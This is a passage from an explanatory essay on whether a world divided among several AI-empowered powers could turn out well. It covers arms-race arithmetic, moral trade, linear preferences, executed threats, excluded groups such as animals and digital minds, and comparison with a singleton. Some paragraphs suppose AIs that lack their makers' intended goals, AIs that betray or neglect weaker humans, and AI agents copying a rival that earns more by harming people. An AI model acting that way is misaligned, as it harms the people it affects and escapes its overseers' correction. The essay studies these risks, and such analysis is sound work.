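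The contest for a prize gives a similar result. Suppose the rivals agree to cut their total spending to 10% of the prize's value, with each spending an equal share, and one of them secretly spends whatever is best for itself.

| Rivals | Each one's gain if all comply | A cheat's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 9% | 49% |

A rival that cheats raises its own gain by about a third if there are two rivals, and more than fivefold if there are ten. Two powers can also agree on a milder limit, such as each spending 15% of the prize instead of the 25% it would spend without a deal. Each then gains 35% of the prize, and a cheat would gain only about 37.5%. Together the powers still waste 30% of the prize, but this limit needs much less monitoring than deep cuts in arms would.

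Assadi gives a real example of many small parties limiting themselves. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit the number of licenses and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored each other and enforced the rules themselves. This was easier because they all worked in the same waters and could see who was in the wrong place, an advantage that settlers light-years apart wouldn't have.

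Assadi sees three ways to keep competition from producing a future that almost nobody would have chosen: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a defensive advantage large enough that a power can safely ignore its competitors. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the previous ones have failed, the chance that all three fail is 12.5%. Assadi treats a figure like this as a lower bound on the chance of such a future, because a world government could exist and still not control competition.

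Millidge distinguishes an oligopoly of a few AIs from a "fully diluted" world with enormous numbers of them. Selection matters less in an oligopoly, because a few powers can foresee where competition is leading and plan around it. In a footnote, Millidge suggests that the leading AIs could end a stalemate by sharing the universe in proportion to their power on Earth. Such a deal would limit competition only between the powers. Each power might still contain billions of competing minds, and would have to control that competition itself.

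### Mistakes that competition corrects

Rivalry also has benefits. If one AI ends up ruling everything, its developers get only one try at giving it the right values. Millidge argues that in a world with many AIs of similar strength, a flawed early one matters less, because people can learn from it and better ones will replace it. Researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without seeing it or its precursors, but a few years of trial and error with earlier systems produced methods that worked reasonably well. If no lead is decisive, developers a few months behind also have less to fear, and so feel less pressure to take shortcuts.

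Competition removes only the mistakes that put an AI at a disadvantage. If an AI neglects people and earns more as a result, its competitors will copy it. Correcting that kind of mistake requires someone who notices the harm and has the power to stop it.

Millidge argued in a 2025 keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop that competition can create good values as well as destroy them. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has taken over, because each kind's success creates openings for rivals. Animals evolved friendship, curiosity and anger at cheats under harsh competition. Groups that cooperate can beat individuals that don't, so AIs might develop similar values for the same reasons.

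According to Millidge, cooperation between competitors depends on conditions that AIs may not meet. The competitors must have roughly equal power, remember how others have treated them, and have something to gain from trade. They must also be unable to calculate the consequences of every choice, which is why people rely on simple rules such as not stealing. An AI that could work out exactly when betrayal pays would not need such a rule. Even if AIs learn to cooperate with each other, they may not cooperate with people, who would be much weaker and might have little to offer.

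## Whether stable, divided power gives a good outcome

Suppose several powers have made peace, expect it to last, and waste little on weapons or racing. The outcome could still be bad. Two governments could divide up space and fill it with monuments to their leaders, or run their economies on digital minds that suffer. The argument that a divided world would turn out well therefore needs more premises:

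1. Between them, the powers represent a wide range of values, including good ones.
2. The holders of different values can trade with each other.
3. Trade gives each of them most of what it wants.
4. The bargain leaves out nobody whose interests matter.

If all four conditions hold, the people with the best values get most of what they would have achieved by ruling alone, and nobody has to decide in advance whose values are best.

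### The case for dividing power

If a single AI runs the world and has bad goals, nobody can correct it. Suppose instead that five powers each rely on an AI with an independent 70% chance of having the goals its makers intended. There is a 99.8% chance that at least one has the intended goals, but also an 83% chance that at least one doesn't. So the advantage of having several AIs depends on whether the good ones can contain the bad ones. That advantage shrinks if the powers train their AIs in similar ways, because the same flaw may then appear in all of them.

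People might also be too weak to control any superintelligence but strong enough to tip a contest between two evenly matched ones. Both would then have a reason to treat people well, at least while the contest was close.

As Bostrom noted, people can leave a badly run state if there are others to go to, and reformers can point to a place that works better. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a related case for governing even the far future through markets and democracy. They compare current worries about the future to those of Karl Marx, who expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis. Marx identified real problems, such as downward pressure on wages, but he didn't foresee the welfare state and other corrections that liberal countries made. Goldstein and Salib imagine planets that mostly govern themselves, within a loose federation that sets basic rules for peaceful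 relations.

This argument supports a divided world only if the powers are liberal. Five dictatorships at peace might all close their borders, so nobody could leave.

Defenders of divided power also expect large gains from bargaining. Many deals that would benefit everyone involved never happen today because people can't find each other, agree on terms or trust each other to deliver. AI representatives could search for partners, negotiate constantly and check the results. Powers that cooperated this way could spend part of the gains on shared defenses, which would make their group safer to join and riskier to attack.

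### Moral trade

Some of these deals would be between parties with different ethical views. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) uses the term "moral trade" for trade that is possible only because the parties' moral views differ. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to help the poor. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat, and both think the world is better for it. In another, two colleagues plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control campaign. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to a charity they both like instead.

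Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, applies this idea to space. Most people might want a pleasant, human-scale civilization, while a smaller group wants to create as much happiness as possible. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy, which would give each a future very close to the best it could imagine.

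As a made-up example, suppose there are 1,000 galaxies. The Milky Way alone would give the first group 99% of what it wants, while the second group values all the galaxies equally. If they split every galaxy in half, each group gets about half of what it wants. If they trade so that the first group gets the Milky Way and the second gets the rest, the first gets 99% of what it wants and the second gets 99.9%. Even a tiny minority might be able to get the distant galaxies by giving up little in return, if few others wanted them.

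Groups could also trade because one wants habitable planets and another wants to preserve beautiful regions, or because one wants its share sooner than another does. Forethought suggests that groups that disagree about which moral view is correct could exchange influence, so that each has more if its own view turns out to be right. They would need an AI they all trusted to settle which view is right.

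Ord saw lack of trust as the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to trust that Paul has really given up meat. She also has to trust that he wouldn't have given it up anyway, because if he would have, she is paying for nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible, which would solve the first problem. But a contract can't establish what somebody would have done without it. A power might pretend to be about to strip-mine a beautiful region so that others would pay it not to. They might detect the bluff by inspecting the power's AI, if they could read the AI's plans.

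### When more is always better

Trade works well in the Milky Way example because the first group wants little beyond one galaxy. On some views, each extra galaxy is worth as much as the last. Economists call such preferences linear.

Suppose two groups with linear preferences each own half the galaxies. One wants to fill galaxies with bliss and the other with wisdom. Neither gains from swapping galaxies, because all galaxies are equally useful to both. They can gain only by using the same galaxy for both purposes. If a society of blissful and wise beings is worth 90% as much to each group as its own ideal, they can create it everywhere, and each goes from half of what it wants to 90%. If the best mixture is worth only 40% to each, they do better by each pursuing its own ideal in its own half.

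MacAskill and Moorhouse think good mixtures are unlikely if each view has very exact requirements. Views that look similar may have less to trade than views that look different. For example, two people who each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god may find no compromise, though either could easily make a deal with an environmentalist.

The possible gains from trade are also limited. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that trade between two views that value resources linearly can at most double what each gets. A hundred groups with equal shares could each gain a hundredfold only if a single use of resources were nearly ideal for all of them.

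Great wealth may make linear preferences more common. Once people have everything they want for their own use, they are left with wants that no amount of wealth satisfies. These needn't be altruistic, since someone might want to collect galaxies or to own more of them than a rival does. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away only about 6% of the income their fortunes could earn, which is weak evidence that people don't become much more generous as they get richer.

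They also guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as among people in general. If one person in 1,000 is altruistic in the relevant way, altruists would make up 1% of those competing for the distant galaxies, and would get about 1% of them if wealth were equal and there were no good mixtures.

### Goods that everyone values a little

People with linear preferences can do much better if they share some values. In Forethought's example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each would most like to fill it with simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else values. They all also value a shared good, such as civilizations of happy people, but only a thousandth as much. If each acts alone, each gets one galaxy of copies, worth 1 unit. If they all devote their galaxies to the shared good, each gets a million galaxies worth a thousandth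 of a unit apiece, or 1,000 units in total.

This deal needs many participants. With only five rulers, none would gain unless all of them valued the shared good at least a fifth as much as copies of themselves. But if millions of citizens within one power voted on how to use its galaxies, they could fund the shared good through taxes without a deal with other powers. So how widely each power shares control among its own people may matter more than how many powers there are.

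Each participant would prefer to keep their own galaxy for copies while the others contribute to the shared good. Forethought initially hoped that voluntary contracts could prevent this free riding but found the problem surprisingly hard. People might alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good so that they can avoid contributing. Forethought therefore favors spreading power widely under governments that can tax, and warns against a world of millions of independent states with no way to make anyone contribute.

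The result depends on people's preferences. Someone who always gives a tenth of their income to good causes won't give more even if a million others match the gift. If people share a cruel or pointless value, cooperation will produce more of what that value favors.

### What threats could cost

Bargaining also makes extortion possible. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

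If Bob refuses and Alice does what she threatened, she has executed the threat. This could happen if she had committed to carrying it out and he had committed to never giving in, as in the clashes between commitments described earlier. Even a small amount of this could outweigh a lot of good.

Suppose a share t of all resources goes to carrying out threats and the rest goes to good things. If each unit spent on harm counts w times as much as a unit spent on good, the total value is (1 − t) − wt. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the case where t is 1% and w is 100, which gives a total of 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

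| Weight of harm compared with good | Total value if 1% of resources goes to executed threats | Share of resources that brings the total to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 9% |
| 100 | −0.01 | Just under 1% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 0.1% |

A 2% chance that half of all resources go to executed threats has the same average effect as losing 1% of them for certain. So threats could ruin the expected value of a divided world even if the powers would almost certainly never carry one out.

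Harm could have a high weight for ethical or practical reasons. Many people think preventing terrible suffering matters more than creating happiness. Creating something terrible may also take far fewer resources than creating something good enough to make up for it.

Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they would tend to lose resources to people who are more willing. A group that gave up a tenth of its remaining resources to each of ten successive threats would have 35% left. Surrogate goals could make executed threats less harmful, but they wouldn't necessarily prevent these losses.

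The powers could ban threats, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that all of them would accept a reliable ban or that it would last. Current law shows how hard it is to define a threat. Threatening violence is usually a crime, but it is legal to tell someone you will be sad unless they give you money, even if the thought of your sadness distresses them. A power that expected to gain from making threats would have an incentive to argue for a definition that allowed them.

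MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked into threats in much depth, though they consider the problem important. There is little public writing on it, partly because researchers fear that spreading the ideas could make threats more likely. The 1% and the factor of 100 therefore illustrate how sensitive the result is, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

### Results for different moral views

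Whether trade and compromise lead to a good future also depends on which moral view is correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask when the future would be "mostly great", meaning that it achieves most of the value it could have had. A future far better than the present could still fall short of this standard.

They distinguish views that put a ceiling on goodness, so that beyond some point more good things add almost nothing, from views that don't. Views with a ceiling differ in how they combine good and bad. Some apply the ceiling to the combined total, so extra good can make up for harm. Others total the good and the bad separately, so once the good has reached its ceiling, more good can't make up for further harm.

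The table gives their conclusions if executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources.

| Correct moral view | Is a mostly great future likely? |
|---|---|
| Ceiling on value, good and bad added together, harm not weighted heavily | Yes |
| The same, but with harm weighted heavily | No, because harm outweighs much of the good |
| Ceiling on value, good and bad totaled separately | No, and the total is probably zero at best |
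| No ceiling, harm not weighted heavily | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view mixes unusually well with others |
| No ceiling, harm weighted heavily | No |

If the powers could prevent such threats, the outlook would improve for every view with a ceiling. Compromise would then fall short only for linear views, which gain little from trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that preventing threats is worth a lot of effort, even if it means giving up other benefits. They also recommend giving a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, since this could satisfy those views almost fully while leaving nearly as much for the rest.

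In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Forethought's summary of the essay, MacAskill calls trade and compromise the most likely route to a near-best future. He still guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve only 5% to 10% of its potential value. He calls it a big caveat that this estimate leaves out futures with suffering on a vast scale. Threats are one way such futures could come about, so the estimate may leave out much of the danger of a divided world.

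### Who the bargain leaves out

A party's share in a bargain depends on what it could get, or destroy, by refusing to agree. Suppose powers A and B could each get 0.3 of the total by fighting, and a third group could get nothing. A and B can take 0.5 each without asking the third group, because its refusal changes nothing. If the third group could do damage worth 0.1 by striking or sabotaging machines, A and B would have a reason to offer it as much as 0.1. Ordinary people have this kind of leverage now, but they could lose it if AIs do the work and the fighting.

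Some groups have never had any leverage. Social movements won many past moral advances because mistreated people could protest, strike and argue for themselves. Chickens can't, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. The makers of digital minds could design them never to complain, even if their lives were bad. People who don't exist yet can't object to a treaty that would prevent them from ever existing.

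Such groups depend on someone powerful who cares about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse are hopeful about cases where helping them is cheap. Suppose a minority that cares about digital minds owns 2% of all resources, and treating every digital worker well would cost the workers' owners 0.5% of the total. The minority can pay the owners to do it and still have 1.5% left. If good treatment costs 5%, the minority can't afford it for every worker, and the digital minds get only partial protection.

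Paying for good treatment also rewards whoever would otherwise have behaved badly. An owner of minds who learns that others will pay to prevent suffering may create more minds to collect more payments, which turns moral trade into extortion. A trade that both parties consider an improvement can also be terrible for someone who had no say in it, and Ord sets aside effects on outsiders for most of his paper.

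Space is so large that if just one of several powers cared even slightly about existing people, it could give all of them long and comfortable lives using a minute fraction of what it owned. This is a reason for hope, but those people's welfare would depend on that power's continued goodwill. They would need a treaty to protect them if it later changed its mind, and they would have little to offer in return for one.

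Goldstein and Salib reply to the related worry that whoever grabs resources in space first will keep them forever. They point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to whoever can use them best, and an owner who holds out for too high a price encourages others to invent substitutes. Democracies can also tax the rich and break up monopolies.

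This is a good argument against assuming that initial shares are permanent, but it is weaker for people who have nothing to sell. Workers in Carnegie's time had labor that employers needed, and many could vote. There would also be no government above the superintelligent powers to break up one that owned too much. Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions may need radical changes to include AIs. For example, an AI that can copy itself could otherwise create unlimited numbers of voters.

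Unequal shares also matter less while everyone is getting richer. If everyone's wealth doubles each year, someone with a tenth as much as their neighbor will reach the neighbor's current wealth in a little over three years. But growth stops once the powers have claimed every galaxy within reach, and those with less can then no longer grow to reach what others have.

### Bans and permanent terms

A group can share power and still lose what it values most. If the powers decide by majority vote, the majority may ban things it doesn't care about but a minority values highly. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. They suggest that, on a view that values pleasure above all, these bans may prohibit the best things money can buy. Voters may also support a rule to show loyalty to their side, without thinking much about its effects.

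The timing of the decision also matters. Someone today might give up any claim to distant galaxies in exchange for a long, comfortable life, but once they have that life, they may want the galaxies too. People who care about the distant future could therefore get better terms by bargaining early. It might also be easier to agree on a fair procedure now, because nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection.

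But early terms also reflect whatever the powers believe at the time. If an enforcer makes those terms permanent, a stable peace adds to the danger, because nobody could force the powers to reconsider them.

### Comparison with a singleton

A singleton under one ruler would avoid some of these losses. No rival could threaten it, and it could protect animals and digital minds everywhere with a single decision. However, it would have nobody to trade with, so everything would depend on what the ruler wanted.

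MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think a dictator would have a good chance of working out what is best and doing it, and they were surprised by how many readers of their drafts did. If there is a moral truth, it may seem so alien that a ruler who learned it wouldn't want to follow it. If there isn't, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions, even with superintelligent advisers.

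Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models how many people should share control of the future. It assumes that most of them care only about nearby galaxies. A rare few are committed to the correct values, and equally determined rivals want something incompatible. These two groups divide the distant galaxies in proportion to their numbers. The table assumes that each group makes up one person in 10,000. The last column adds a third group, one person in 100,000, of "destroyers" who would wipe out everything of value.

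| People sharing control | Average share of possible value | The same, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1 million | 50% | Almost 0% |

In this model, five powers with one ruler each are hardly better than a single dictator. The large gains come from sharing control among thousands of people, which a democratic singleton could do as well as a group of separate powers. In Forethought's simple models, the ideal number of people in control is between 10,000 and 1 million. Forethought's best guess is that the true number is higher, partly because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power. The models also assume that the people in control differ as much as randomly chosen humans do, but a small group that seized power together would probably be much more alike.

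Forethought stresses that these numbers depend heavily on guesses. It estimates that somewhere between one in a million and one in four people have the right values. It also thinks one person probably couldn't destroy everything, since the others could demand safeguards before letting anyone leave the solar system.

A few people could still improve their values by arguing with each other, whereas a lone dictator may hear only from flatterers. Forethought expects the first ten to a hundred people to provide most of the benefit of hearing from equals who disagree. A handful of powers would get some of this benefit if their leaders listened to each other.

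The comparison changes if harm matters much more than good. A singleton that used every galaxy for something worthless would score zero, which is slightly better than the −0.01 in the example with threats. But rulers can be cruel without threatening anyone. If one possible ruler in a thousand would devote everything to harm, and harm counts 100 times as much as good, that chance alone contributes −0.1 to the average. So if harm gets a lot of weight, the better arrangement is whichever is less likely to give large resources to someone willing to use them cruelly.

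A singleton could also combine several sets of values. OscarD's joint superintelligence would do this through a "moral parliament" in which the United States and China each had some influence. The founders would still have to decide who got seats. If they allocated seats by power, the parliament would leave out the same people as a treaty between the two countries would.
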